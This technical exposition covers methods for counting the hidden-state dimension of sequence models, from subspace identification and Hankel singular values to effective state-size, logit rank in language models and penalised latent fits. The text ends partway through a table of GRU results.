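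The two algorithms differ in step 4. MOESP estimates the observability matrix, whose blocks are *C*, *CA*, *CA*² and so on, and finds the *A* that turns each block into the next. N4SID estimates the state at every time, then regresses the next state and the current output on the current state and input. Other versions fit a separate regression for each future step and weight the result before computing singular values. *Finite Sample Analysis of Open-loop Subspace Identification Methods* (He, Ziemann and colleagues, 2025) analyses one such version. According to *Finite Sample Analysis for a Class of Subspace Identification Methods* (2024), some variants are equivalent with unlimited data but perform differently on finite samples.

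These regressions detect only linear dependence, which is a serious limitation for sequences of symbols, but on Mess3 they still give the right count. With tokens coded as one-hot vectors, the covariance between two tokens *k* steps apart is 0.85^*k* times a fixed matrix of rank two. The method therefore finds an order of two, which matches the dimension of the belief triangle, although the state it recovers is the best linear summary of the tokens rather than the belief itself.

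Subspace identification estimates an order of zero for the exclusive-or process, which has five hidden states. Any two bits in the process are independent, and the pattern appears only in three bits together, so the covariances between past and future bits are all zero. The Hankel matrix over whole sequences avoids this failure because its entries are probabilities of complete strings.

### Window length and slow modes

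The weak direction in the two-decay example becomes stronger if the table covers more time steps.

| Rows and columns | First singular value | Second singular value | Second value's share of squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.01 | 0.053 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 3.64 | 0.139 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 4.45 | 0.310 | 0.48% |
| 10 | 5.43 | 0.527 | 0.93% |
| 20 | 5.91 | 0.611 | 1.06% |
| No limit | 5.98 | 0.621 | 1.07% |

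With 20 rows, even the 99 per cent cutoff keeps both directions. The two decays are easier to tell apart once the fast one has died away.

A longer window also needs more data. Oymak and Ozay estimate the impulse response by regressing each output on the last *T* inputs, and the effect of older inputs acts as noise. Increasing *T* reduces that noise but adds values to estimate. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error grows with the square root of *T*/*N*, where *N* is the amount of data. The window has to be roughly −1/log ρ steps long, where ρ is the largest pole, which is about 9 steps for a pole of 0.9 and 99 for 0.99.

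Oymak and Ozay tested windows of 6, 12 and 18 steps on random systems with five states and poles between 0 and 0.9. Without noise, the longest window was the most accurate. With noise, all three performed similarly, but the shortest degraded least as the noise increased and needed the least data to give a usable estimate.

Adding more decays makes the problem much harder. Sun and colleagues studied systems whose poles are all real, distinct and between −1 and 1. They proved that the smallest nonzero singular value shrinks faster than any power of the number of states, if the numbers of inputs and outputs stay fixed. The earlier function 1/(1 + *k*), whose singular values fell so quickly, is an extreme case, because it is an equal mixture of every decay factor between 0 and 1:

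$$\int_0^1\lambda^k\,d\lambda=\frac{1}{1+k}$$

A better algorithm would not remove this difficulty, because Sun and colleagues also proved that any unbiased estimator of the poles needs an amount of data that grows faster than any power of the number of states. For the heated plate, which has only three states, the distance between the true and estimated poles stayed above 0.3 for both Ho–Kalman and MOESP, even with 10,000 independent recordings. Sun and colleagues conclude that neither algorithm does better than guessing zero for every pole, but that guess has an error of 0.85, so a distance just above 0.3 would still be an improvement.

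The modulo-10 counter has more states than the plate but doesn't have this problem. All ten of its singular values are 1, and eight of its ten poles are complex numbers that correspond to rotation. A network that keeps several fading averages of the past may therefore seem to have a much smaller state than one that tracks its position in a cycle, even if both need ten numbers.

### Coloured noise

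Noise is coloured if its values are correlated over time. Suppose the sensor in the two-decay example has an error that is 0.8 times its previous value plus a new random number. Past outputs now help to predict the sensor's next error, so N4SID finds a third state, which becomes clearer with more data. Three is the right number of states for predicting the recorded outputs, but the system behind the sensor has only two.

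Independent random inputs can separate the two. If the inputs have variance $\sigma_u^2$, then on average

$$\frac{y_t\,u_{t-k}}{\sigma_u^2}=CA^{k-1}B$$

Noise that is unrelated to the inputs contributes nothing to this average, even if it is correlated over time. Oymak and Ozay's error bounds, however, assume that the noise is uncorrelated over time.

A model that only predicts text has no separate input of this kind. The state it needs includes anything in the past that helps predict the future, such as an author's habits or a scanning error.

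### Choosing the order

An information criterion compares models of different orders by adding a penalty for each parameter to a measure of fit. For *T* observations, *q* parameters and a mean squared prediction error of *s*², the two best-known criteria are

$$\mathrm{AIC}=T\ln s^2+2q,\qquad \mathrm{BIC}=T\ln s^2+q\ln T$$

The preferred model has the lowest total. With one input and one output, each additional state adds two parameters.

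In the two-decay example, suppose the inputs and the measurement noise are independent with variance 1. The best one-state model has an error of about 1.25, and the true model has an error of 1. After 100 steps, the second state lowers the first term by about 22 and raises the penalty by 4 under AIC and 9.2 under BIC, so both criteria would usually choose the correct order. They work here, where the 99 per cent cutoff on the small table failed, because they use predictions over the whole response and compare the gain with the noise.

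The criteria depend on a correct model of the noise. If the noise is coloured, extra states improve the predictions, so the criteria favour including them. The criteria also work poorly for a trained network whose outputs are exact. With no noise to limit how small the error can get, any improvement in fit eventually outweighs the penalty as *T* grows, so the chosen order keeps rising until the model reproduces the network completely.

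Finite-sample guarantees bound the error in the estimated Hankel matrix. If the error's spectral norm is less than half the smallest nonzero singular value of the true matrix, a threshold at half that value recovers the order exactly. By Weyl's inequality, the error cannot move any singular value across the threshold.

For the three-by-three table, the error must be less than 0.07. With inputs and noise of equal variance and a long enough regression window, each value of the impulse response has a standard error of about 0.01 after 10,000 steps. Oymak and Ozay bound the error in the table by √3 times the combined error of the five values, or about 0.04, which is below the limit. After 100 steps the bound is about 0.4, which is too large. The guarantee also requires knowing in advance how weak the weakest real direction is.

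Known guarantees for the poles also weaken quickly as the order $n$ grows. *Finite Sample Analysis of System Poles for Ho-Kalman Algorithm* (2025) gives an error bound that shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n)}$ for a recording of length $T$. Halving the bound takes four times as much data for one state, 16 times for two and 1,024 times for five.

### Hankel singular values in state-space layers

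Some recent sequence models, including S4 and S5, are built from linear state-space systems with nonlinear steps between them. For each of these layers the matrices *A*, *B* and *C* are known, so nobody has to estimate an impulse response. The singular values of the layer's infinite Hankel matrix, its Hankel singular values, come directly from two matrices called Gramians. These solve

$$APA^\top-P+BB^\top=0,\qquad A^\top QA-Q+C^\top C=0$$

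*P* is the covariance of the state when the inputs are independent with variance 1, so it measures controllability. *Q* measures observability, since $x^\top Qx$ is the total squared output that follows state *x* with no further input. The Hankel singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of *PQ*.

For the two-decay system, both Gramians are

$$P=Q=\begin{pmatrix}5.26&1.82\\1.82&1.33\end{pmatrix}$$

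and the Hankel singular values are 5.98 and 0.62, as in the last row of the table of window lengths. PCA on the state would use *P* alone, so its result would depend on how the state is scaled. Rescaling a coordinate changes *Q* in the opposite way, so the eigenvalues of *PQ* stay the same.

They also limit the damage from compression. A smaller system with *r* states exists whose output differs from the original by at most

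$$2\,\|u\|\,(\sigma_{r+1}+\dots+\sigma_n)$$

where ‖*u*‖ is the size of the whole input sequence. In the example, reducing two states to one costs at most 1.24 times the input, while the full system can amplify an input up to twelvefold.

In *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025) found that the Hankel singular values fall slowly after ordinary training, so the layers compress poorly. They added the sum of these values to the training loss. Computing this sum at every training step would normally take time proportional to *n*³, but building *A* from two-by-two rotation blocks reduces this to *n*². On the Long Range Arena, a set of long-sequence tasks, their layers were up to ten times more compressible than standard ones while accuracy stayed high.

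Given this result, the count for a standard layer may not be the number of states its task requires. Networks with similar accuracy can have very different Hankel singular values, depending on the training loss. The values also describe only one layer and don't account for which inputs it receives. They can include a direction that would matter only for inputs the layer never receives, or one whose effect on the layer's output is lost in later layers.

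### Effective state-size

Attention layers have no fixed *A*, *B* and *C*, but their outputs are weighted sums of their inputs. *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues, 2025) uses this to extend the Hankel rank to most modern layers. A layer is written as *y* = *Tu*, where $T_{ij}$ is the weight of input *j* in output *i*. In an attention layer, *T* contains the attention weights.

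The effective state-size at position *i* is the rank of the block of *T* with the columns before *i* and the rows from *i* onwards. This block describes how past inputs affect present and future outputs. In the two-decay system, it is the Hankel matrix with its columns in reverse order.

As with the Hankel matrix, the rank cannot exceed the number of values that a recurrent layer stores at position *i*. If *T* is the same for every input, some recurrence stores exactly as many values as the rank, so the effective state-size is the minimum number of values needed.

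In attention layers *T* depends on the input, and the rank is only a lower bound on the state size. Suppose a layer has read two numbers and the next token determines which one it must output. The block for that sequence is (1, 0) if the token selects the first number and (0, 1) if it selects the second, so the rank is one either way. But a recurrence that produces the same outputs has to store both numbers until the token arrives, because it would need the token in advance to store only the right one.

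In practice, Parnichkun and colleagues use two soft versions of the rank. The tolerance version counts the singular values above a chosen threshold, and the entropy version is Roy and Vetterli's effective rank. For the three-by-three table for the two decays, the tolerance version is 2 at a threshold of 0.001 and the entropy version is 1.17.

The entropy version divides by the sum of the singular values, so it doesn't depend on their overall size. Eight equal singular values of 0.000001 would give an entropy count of 8, although the layer passes on almost nothing. The team therefore used the tolerance version to look for layers that had stopped using their memory.

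### The recall experiments

The main test was a recall task in which a model reads key-value pairs and must later give the value for each key that reappears. The number of pairs ranged from 8 to 128 and the sequence length from 64 to 2,048 tokens. Parnichkun and colleagues trained networks with two layers of either standard softmax attention or one of three kinds of linear attention, which stores the past in a state of fixed size. The capacity of that state ranged from 8 to 128 per channel (coordinate of the layer).

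Effective state-size per pair correlated with accuracy much more strongly than capacity per pair did. The correlation largely disappeared without the division by the number of pairs, as we would expect if harder tasks need more memory.

Networks failed in two ways. Those with a capacity of only 8 used nearly all of it and became less accurate as the number of pairs grew. With 128 pairs, two kinds of linear attention kept a low effective state-size even when they had unused capacity. In both, a trained matrix *A* makes old information fade, whereas the third kind keeps *A* fixed at the identity. On sequences of 4,096 tokens with 128 pairs, both were less accurate than the third kind, but penalising the distance between *A* and the identity made them more accurate than it.

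These experiments support effective state-size as an indicator of how much memory a layer uses, but they do not test it as a count of states. The team averaged it over layers, channels and sequences, and compared it with accuracy rather than with a known number of dimensions. In softmax attention it also fell steadily during much of training, even after the network had solved the task, so a network can perform the task perfectly at more than one effective state-size.

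In language models, the measure changes from token to token. It drops at tokens that separate passages and, in Llama3-8B, also at closing braces in code. A comparison of designs used four models with a billion parameters each. The drop appeared at a threshold of 0.01 for softmax attention, but only at 0.1 and 1.0 for the two kinds of linear attention with a trained *A*. The third kind of linear attention showed no drop at any threshold. Using only the 0.01 threshold would have suggested that softmax attention is the only design that adjusts its memory in this way.

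Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, examined the stored state itself. In linear attention this is a matrix, to which each token adds the outer product of a value vector and a key vector. They found that in trained models its singular values are concentrated in a few directions. This does not show that the models need few dimensions, because the directions may differ between contexts. Even rank-one matrices together span the entire space of matrices. But Nazari and Rusch also found that they could often halve the state by removing the same key and query channels for every context, with only a modest increase in perplexity. This is better evidence that the state is larger than necessary.

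### Linear networks that learn the state

*Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (Sattar, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary training can produce the same state that subspace identification computes in separate steps. The paper's network takes the last *L* inputs and outputs of a linear system, compresses them linearly into *h* hidden numbers, and predicts the next *H* outputs linearly from those. The map from past to future therefore has rank at most *h*, so training amounts to searching for a low-rank version of the past-to-future matrix.

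With enough data, the hidden layer's activations provably approach the estimates of a Kalman filter, up to an invertible linear map. The Kalman filter is the best linear method for estimating a hidden state from noisy outputs, and it normally requires full knowledge of the system. The gap between the mapped activations and the filter's estimates shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the training sequence's length.

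The theorem has several conditions:

- The noise and the training inputs are Gaussian and independent over time, and no direction of the state grows exponentially.
- The windows are long enough for every direction of the state to be controllable and observable. *L* also has to exceed the memory of the Kalman filter, while a larger *H* than necessary weakens the bound.
- Training has found the global minimum, and the error in the learned map is at most half its smallest real singular value.
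- The number of hidden units equals the true order.

On the third condition, Sattar and colleagues prove that every local minimum of the loss is global. They leave open whether gradient descent always reaches one under their limit on the weights. Because of the last condition, the theorem assumes the dimensionality instead of estimating it.

In simulations with the correct number of hidden units, a linear map from the activations to the Kalman estimates had an average R² of 0.998 or more for random four-state systems. The average was about 0.995 for an eight-state model of an underwater vehicle and 0.98 for a ten-state model of an aircraft, where the R² for one coordinate was only about 0.82.

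The high R² on the test sequence cannot confirm that the hidden layer holds four states. When *H* was 1, the network predicted only three outputs, so the ideal map from past to future had rank at most three, yet the regression still recovered all four state coordinates almost perfectly. This was probably possible because every input in the test sequence was the same slow sine wave with gradually growing amplitude, which moves the state mainly in two dimensions.

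Sattar and colleagues did search for the order in another experiment, by training networks with one to ten hidden units on a four-state system. The average training loss over ten runs was 309.6 with one unit and 0.666 with two. It was lowest with four, at 0.618, but seven and eight units gave 0.621 and 0.623, and the standard deviation between runs was about 0.04. These differences are too small to identify four as the order, although the search did rule out one. Training loss is also the wrong quantity to minimise, because a larger network can copy a smaller one by leaving units unused. With perfect training on the same data, the loss would therefore never rise as units are added. The average nevertheless rose to 0.720 with three units, which suggests that differences in how well training went were as large as the effect of the extra units.

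## Language models and the approximate rank of their logits

Effective state-size describes a single layer, but a language model has many layers with nonlinear steps between them. A count for the whole model therefore has to come from its inputs and outputs, as the Hankel rank of probabilities does. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built a Hankel-like table of log probabilities and measured its singular values in models with up to seven billion parameters. The values fall smoothly, without a gap, so the approximate rank depends on how much error one accepts.

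### The extended logit matrix

A logit is the score a model gives to a token before the softmax, the final step that exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a table of logits needs a convention. Golowich and colleagues take the logarithm of each token's probability and subtract the average over the vocabulary Σ:

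$$L(z\mid w)=\log P(z\mid w)-\frac{1}{|\Sigma|}\sum_{z'}\log P(z'\mid w)$$

Here *w* is the context and *z* is the next token. If the only two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the logarithms are −0.22 and −1.61, and the mean-centred logits are 0.69 and −0.69. Exponentiating these logits gives 2 and 0.5, which are in the same ratio as 0.8 and 0.2.

The extended logit matrix has a row for each history *h* and a column for each pair of a future *f* and a next token *z*. Each entry is *L*(*z* | *hf*), the logit of *z* after *h* followed by *f*. If the futures include every sequence of up to *n* tokens, one row is enough to compute the probability of every continuation of up to *n* + 1 tokens. A model's logit rank is the highest rank this matrix can have for any choice of histories and futures.

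### Why the table uses logarithms

A language model's table of probabilities, with a row for each history and a column for each continuation, is far from low rank. The same three researchers explain why in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025). If we sample any practical number of histories, their likely continuations hardly overlap. Each row is large only where the other rows are almost zero, so the rows are linearly independent and the rank is about the number of histories.

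Copying is an extreme example of how much lower the approximate rank can be for logits than for probabilities. Suppose a model reads 20 random bits and must then repeat them. There are 1,048,576 possible histories, and each makes a different continuation certain, so the probability table has rank 1,048,576. With logits, 21 numbers are enough to approximate the task as closely as we like, 20 to store the bits and one constant. To output a bit, the model subtracts one half from the stored value and multiplies the result by a large number, which makes the correct bit almost certain.

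*The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) found that both HMMs and transformers predicted better when their hidden state determined logits than when it mixed probability distributions.

Logarithms can also raise the rank. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. The process has two hidden states and a Hankel rank of 2. After *k* more heads than tails, the log-odds of another head are

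$$\log\frac{4^{k+1}+1}{4^{k}+4}$$

which gives 0, 0.75, 1.18 and 1.33 for *k* from 0 to 3 and levels off at log 4. From *k* = 2 onwards, this function is a constant plus infinitely many terms in 4^(−*k*), 4^(−2*k*), 4^(−3*k*) and so on. A linear machine needs a coordinate for each term, so the logit rank is infinite. An observer needs only the number *k*.

### The width cap on next-token logits

If the only future is the empty one, the table has a row for each context and a column for each token. A transformer computes each logit in this next-token logit matrix as the scalar product of its final activations with a fixed vector for the token, so the matrix's rank is at most *d*, the number of final activations, regardless of the task. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. It is 2,560 in a model with 2.8 billion parameters studied in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data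 with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026).

An outsider can use the ceiling on rank to find a model's width. Mehrotra, Saberi and Velegkas (2026), in their slides *Rethinking Foundations Real-World ML*, cite an attack that recovered the exact width of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. The width is an upper limit on that rank, and the designers chose it before training.

*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that, despite the cap, two dimensions are enough for a model to give the most likely token its correct probability to any desired precision, however large the vocabulary.

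The width of the last layer does not limit the rank of the extended matrix either. For example, a model could have a single final activation *g* and two tokens, a and b, whose logits are *g* and −*g*. Its next-token matrix has rank 1. If *g* is 1 when the number of a's in the context is a multiple of ten, and 0 otherwise, the extended matrix contains the table of the modulo-10 counter, so its rank is 10. Since *g* could be any function of the joined text, the rank could be as high as the number of histories. The width therefore does not guarantee a low extended rank, so finding one would be a discovery about the trained model.

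### The machine that matches an exact logit rank

A finite Hankel rank corresponds to a weighted automaton, and a finite logit rank corresponds to an input-switched affine network. Foerster and colleagues proposed this design in 2017 as a recurrent network that would be easy to interpret. Each token selects a matrix that updates the state linearly, and the only nonlinearity is the softmax at the output. In the time-varying version, the matrices may also depend on the position *t*:

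$$z_t\sim\mathrm{softmax}(B_t\,x_{t-1}),\qquad x_t=A_{z_t,t}\,x_{t-1}$$

The word "affine" allows for a constant added at each update, which an extra coordinate fixed at 1 can supply.

Golowich and colleagues proved that a model of sequences of length *T* is equivalent to a time-varying network with *d* state numbers if and only if the extended logit matrix has rank at most *d* at every point where a sequence can be split. The proof follows the one for Hankel rank, but it chooses *d* histories of each length instead of futures. The state is the list of coefficients that express a history's row in terms of the chosen rows. The update matrices vary with length because the chosen histories do.

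This result requires mean-centring because a log-probability is a score minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, and that logarithm is not linear in the state. Mean-centring replaces it with the average score, which is linear. The matrices must also be allowed to vary with position, since a network with fixed matrices may need up to *Td* numbers to do the same.

A state can be hard to find even when the logit rank is small. Suppose each sequence consists of random bits followed by one bit that usually equals the parity of a secret subset of them. Only the running parity of the subset affects later bits, so the logit rank is at most 2. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, however, no efficient algorithm can learn this process from samples. An efficient algorithm exists if the experimenter can query the logits after any chosen context. An estimate based on text alone can therefore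 miss a state of two numbers, as subspace identification missed the state of the exclusive-or process.

### Singular values of trained models

Golowich and colleagues filled in tables for five trained models: OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b, Gemma-1b and Mamba-1.4b, a state-space model rather than a transformer. The histories and futures were snippets from different Wikipedia passages, with histories of 50 to 200 characters and futures of up to about 150. The largest tables had about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a full table of that size would have ten trillion entries, so they kept 50 tokens per future, which left five billion.

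In every trained model the singular values followed an approximate power law:

$$\sigma_i\approx C\,i^{-\alpha}$$

Golowich and colleagues report an exponent α of 0.536 for OLMo-7b and between 0.561 and 0.573 for the four smaller models. They also tested OLMo-1b on other kinds of text, using about 4,000 histories and futures, and found exponents from 0.539 for web pages to 0.598 for arXiv papers.

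The singular values fall much more steeply than chance would produce. If a table of 10,000 rows and 500,000 columns contained independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, all its singular values would lie between about 607 and 807. By contrast, with an exponent of 0.536, the hundredth singular value is about a twelfth of the first.

Training produces much of this structure. OLMo-1b had an exponent of only 0.374 before its first training step. The error of a low-rank approximation dropped sharply early in training and then rose slowly towards its final value. The transformers trained on five noisy processes similarly contracted early and spread out later.

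That error is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence. Golowich and colleagues replaced the table with an approximation of rank *r*, converted both tables to probabilities and compared the two distributions for every history and future. For OLMo-7b, the error fell as a power law as the rank rose from 5 to 500. Their plot shows the error on a scale of about 0.1 to 0.6 nats, but they don't list the values.

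The divergence measures prediction quality better than squared error in the logits, which weights improbable and probable tokens equally. If a token has a probability of one in a million and its logit is wrong by 3, the squared error rises by 9 but the divergence rises by less than 0.00002 nats. A small squared error guarantees a small divergence, because the average divergence is at most half the average squared error per context. The reverse does not hold, so a count based on squared weight can be higher than good predictions require.

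The choice of tokens may make the rank look smaller. The 50 tokens kept for each future are the ones most likely to follow it without the history. If a history introduces a Dr Okonkwo and the future ends with "the prize went to Dr", the name is likely only because of the history, and the table may leave it out. Some of the entries that depend most on memory are therefore missing. Keeping 200 tokens, or 50 random ones, gave similar exponents (0.543 and 0.527), but neither choice is sure to include such names. The snippets are also too short to reveal anything a model tracks over several pages.

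### Directions that recur with other futures

A direction in the table might depend on which futures were sampled. To test this, Golowich and colleagues shuffled the tokens among all the futures, which turned the futures into nonsense, and computed a second table for the same histories. They compared the spaces spanned by the leading directions of the two tables, at ranks from 10 to 322. Many of the angles between these spaces were close to zero, far more than for random spaces of the same size. Different trained models also shared many directions.

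This is the closest the study comes to a repeated trial, and it is good evidence that many of the leading directions describe the histories themselves. It could also yield a count of the directions that reappear with new futures. Golowich and colleagues did not calculate that count, which would require a rule for how small an angle counts as a match. Random spaces are a weak comparison for setting that rule, because even an untrained OLMo-1b shared slightly more with the trained models than random spaces would.

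### From a power law to a count

Whether a low-rank approximation works for large tables depends on whether the exponent α is above ½. The squared weight of the *i*th direction is proportional to *i*^(−2α). If α is above ½, these squared weights have a finite sum even when the table is infinite, so a fixed number of directions can hold 90 per cent of the total. At exactly ½, the sum is proportional to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit, so the share held by any fixed number of directions shrinks towards zero as the table grows. Below ½, the number of directions needed to hold 90 per cent is a fixed fraction of the table's size.

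All five trained models are above the line, and Golowich and colleagues conclude that a constant rank is enough for any chosen error, however large the table. This is correct if the power law holds exactly, but the constant can be enormous. The table below gives how many directions would be needed to hold 90 per cent of the squared weight.

| α | Where it occurs | Directions among 10,000 | Directions in an unlimited table |
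|---|---|---|---|
| 0.374 | OLMo-1b before training | 6,800 | No finite number |
| 0.536 | OLMo-7b | 2,600 | 44 trillion |
| 0.561 | OLMo-1b | 1,800 | 90 million |
| 0.573 | Llama-1b | 1,500 | 4 million |
| 0.6 | Close to OLMo-1b on arXiv papers | 940 | 57,000 |

These figures leave out the largest singular value, as the published fits do. Including it could lower the counts considerably, but part of its size is unrelated to memory. If a model ignored the history completely, all the rows of the table would be identical, and the table would still have one nonzero singular value.

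The result is no better under the paper's definition of approximation error, which is the root of the summed squared errors divided by the root of the table's summed squared entries. Keeping 90 per cent of the squared weight gives an error of 0.32. In an unlimited table, the error shrinks in proportion to *r*^(½−α), so halving it takes about 230 million times as many directions for OLMo-7b, and 1,024 times as many if the exponent α is 0.6. The slides by Mehrotra and colleagues describe OLMo-1b's table as "well-approximated by a constant rank matrix" at 99 per cent accuracy. If that means 99 per cent of the squared weight, the constant rank is about 14 quadrillion.

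These large numbers are extrapolated far beyond the tables measured, which had between 2,500 and 10,000 histories. The exponent hardly changed across those tables, but a fall from 0.536 to 0.52 would raise the unlimited count from 44 trillion to about 6 × 10²⁴, and at 0.5 there would be no finite count. Golowich and colleagues note that the exponent tends to fall slightly as the tables grow. They suggest this may explain the lower exponents with 200 tokens and with random tokens, but those tables were smaller than the main one, so the effect should have raised their exponents.

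Without extrapolation, the count depends mostly on the size of the table. At OLMo-7b's exponent, doubling the number of histories from 10,000 to 20,000 would raise the count from 2,600 to about 4,500. A spectrum of this shape can show, for example, that rank 500 reproduces these predictions to within a given error, but it has no cutoff that separates the state from the remainder.

The second paper therefore makes the error part of the definition. A model has ε-approximate logit rank *d* if tables of rank *d* match its logits to within ε on average, with histories and futures drawn mostly from the model's own text. Golowich and colleagues measured this error for OLMo2-1b on 4,000 histories and futures of up to 20 tokens. The error fell roughly as *d*^(−0.1), so halving it would take about a thousand times the rank. Their guarantee that an algorithm can learn such a model efficiently applies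 only if the error falls much faster. A simplified version of the algorithm nevertheless learned a model of rank 4,000 from TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories. The learned model's output was readable but did not always make sense, as when a baby bear "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

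## Fitting too many latent variables and penalising the surplus

The singular values of a language model's logits fall smoothly, so the experimenter has to choose a cutoff. Another approach is to fit a second, simpler model to the network's predictions or activations. The experimenter gives this model more latent variables than it should need, adds a penalty for using them, and counts the ones still in use after training. The experimenter then has to choose the strength of the penalty instead of a cutoff.

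### How a penalty removes a latent

The fitted model minimises a total of two terms:

$$\text{total loss}=\text{prediction error}+\lambda\times\text{penalty}$$

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the data are a trained network's probabilities, the prediction error can be the divergence between those probabilities and the fitted model's.

Some penalties only weaken surplus latents, while others remove them. Take a single latent whose best strength without a penalty is *s*, a positive number, and let *z* be its strength with the penalty. With a squared penalty and with an absolute-value penalty, the losses are

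$$\tfrac12(s-z)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}z^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac12(s-z)^2+\lambda|z|$$

The first is smallest at *z* = *s*/(1 + λ), which is never zero. The second is smallest at *z* = *s* − λ, or at zero if λ is larger than *s*, a rule called soft-thresholding.

The difference comes from the slopes at zero. Raising *z* slightly above zero reduces the error at rate *s*. A squared penalty is flat at zero, so a small positive *z* always lowers the total of error and penalty. An absolute-value penalty rises at rate λ from the start, so using the latent lowers the total only if *s* is greater than λ.

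A latent usually has several weights, and it is removed only when all of them are zero. If a latent has weights 0.3 and 0.4, an absolute-value penalty of strength 0.35 on each weight shrinks them to 0 and 0.05, so the latent remains. A group penalty applies to the length of the whole weight vector, here 0.5. It shrinks both weights by the same factor, so they reach zero together, at a strength of 0.5.

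The nuclear norm extends the idea to matrices. It is the sum of the singular values, so penalising it soft-thresholds every singular value and lowers the rank. Schwerdtner and colleagues added a sum of this kind to the training loss of their state-space layers.

A squared penalty can also remove latents if it applies to both their incoming and outgoing weights. A latent with incoming weight *a* and outgoing weight *b* has strength *ab*. For a given strength, the smallest value of ½(*a*² + *b*²) is |*ab*|, so the squared penalty on the weights acts as an absolute-value penalty on the latent's strength. Penalising only one weight would achieve little, because the model could shrink that weight and enlarge the other to compensate.

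### The penalty chooses the count

The three-by-three table for the system with two decays had singular values of 3.64 and 0.139, and the correct count was two. Here is what each penalty does to them:

| Strength λ | Squared penalty | Nuclear norm | Count with the nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.47 and 0.132 | 3.59 and 0.089 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 3.31 and 0.126 | 3.54 and 0.039 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 3.17 and 0.121 | 3.49 and 0 | 1 |
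| 4 | 0.73 and 0.028 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The nuclear norm gives an exact count at every penalty strength, but the table doesn't show which strength to use. A penalty of 0.15 removes a real state because that state is weak.

The usual way to choose λ is to fit the model on part of the data and measure its error on the rest. This works well for prediction but tends to keep too many latents. Suppose a fit contains ten real directions, measured almost exactly, and five directions of pure noise, which have a strength of 0.1 in the training data and are absent from the held-out data. Removing the noise takes a penalty of 0.1, but that penalty also shrinks every real direction by 0.1. The squared error on the held-out data is

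$$10\lambda^2+5(0.1-\lambda)^2$$

for penalties up to 0.1. It is lowest at λ = 0.033, where all five noise directions survive and the count is 15.

Refitting solves this problem. The experimenter uses the penalty only to choose which latents to keep, then refits those latents without it. This restores the real directions to full strength, so the held-out error is zero with ten latents and 0.05 with 15, and the count is correct.

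Many of these models can also reach different solutions from different random starting weights. Repeating the fit with several seeds shows whether the count depends on those weights. All the runs can still give the same wrong count, because a penalty that is too strong can remove the same weak state every time.

Held-out data are less useful when the target is a trained network with exact outputs, because without noise the chosen number of latent variables can keep rising, as it can with AIC and BIC. New contexts can still show that the fitted model has memorised the old ones.

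### A cost for the information in each latent

Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, penalise the information that each latent carries from one step to the next. Their model is a recurrent network with five latents. Each latent has its own small network to update it, and passes through a noisy channel, or bottleneck, at every step. If the latent's value is *z*, the rest of the model receives a random number with mean *mz* and variance σ. Training adjusts both *m* and σ, and each use of the channel costs

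$$\tfrac12\left(m^2z^2+\sigma-1-\ln\sigma\right)$$

The penalty is zero when *m* is 0 and σ is 1. The output is then pure noise, and the bottleneck is closed. Sending a precise value incurs a high penalty, averaging 2.3 nats per step for a latent with variance 1 when *m* = 1 and σ = 0.01. Similar bottlenecks limit the inputs to each update network. The total loss is the prediction error plus β times the sum of these penalties.

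A simplified calculation shows why the bottlenecks on weak latents close completely. Suppose that knowing a latent exactly reduces the prediction error by *g* nats per step, and that noise removes a share of this gain proportional to its variance. The best noise variance is then β/(2*g*), and the bottleneck closes once β reaches 2*g*. A latent worth 0.01 nats per step would close at β = 0.02. Miller and colleagues count a bottleneck as open if σ is below 0.3, so they would count this latent only for β below 0.006.

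The first tests of the method used three simulated agents with known latents. Two of the agents repeatedly choose between two options whose chances of reward drift over time. The Q-learning agent keeps a running average of the rewards from each option, so it has two latents. The actor-critic agent keeps one average of all rewards and a preference for each option. Its equations contain three variables, but the two preferences are always equal and opposite, so it also has two latents. The third agent receives pulses from the left and the right and tracks the difference between the two counts, up to a limit, so it has one latent.

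With a suitable β, the fitted networks had two, two and one open latents, which closely followed the true ones over time. Miller and colleagues also varied β over nine values from 0.00001 to 0.1, fitting three networks at each. High values gave too few latents and worse predictions, while low values gave too many latents but usually good predictions. The simplest of the networks that predicted well reliably had the correct structure.

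This is good evidence that the method can count one or two latents, but the data were plentiful, with 500,000 choices from each of the first two agents and 200,000 from the third. The selection rule also needs a clear drop in prediction quality when a real latent is lost.

In data from living animals, the count depended on β. Three networks fitted to the same rat's choices had one open latent at β = 0.03, two at 0.01 and three at 0.003. By the calculation above, a latent has to reduce the prediction loss by about 0.05 nats per choice to count at β = 0.03, but by only 0.005 at 0.003. The best model that researchers had designed by hand for these data has three latents. Networks trained at β = 0.003 predicted about as well as that model, and those trained at 0.001 did slightly better.

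### Adding units until prediction stops improving

The opposite approach starts with one hidden unit and adds more until the predictions stop improving. Miller and colleagues tried this too, using gated recurrent units (GRUs), a standard recurrent design. The table shows how many percentage points the second and third units added to the average probability the model gave to the agent's actual choice.

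| Simulated agent | True latents | Gain from second unit | Gain from third unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 | 0.72 | 0.002 |
| Actor-critic | 2 | 1.38 | 0.01 |
| Bounded accumulator | 1 | −0.008 | 0.009 |

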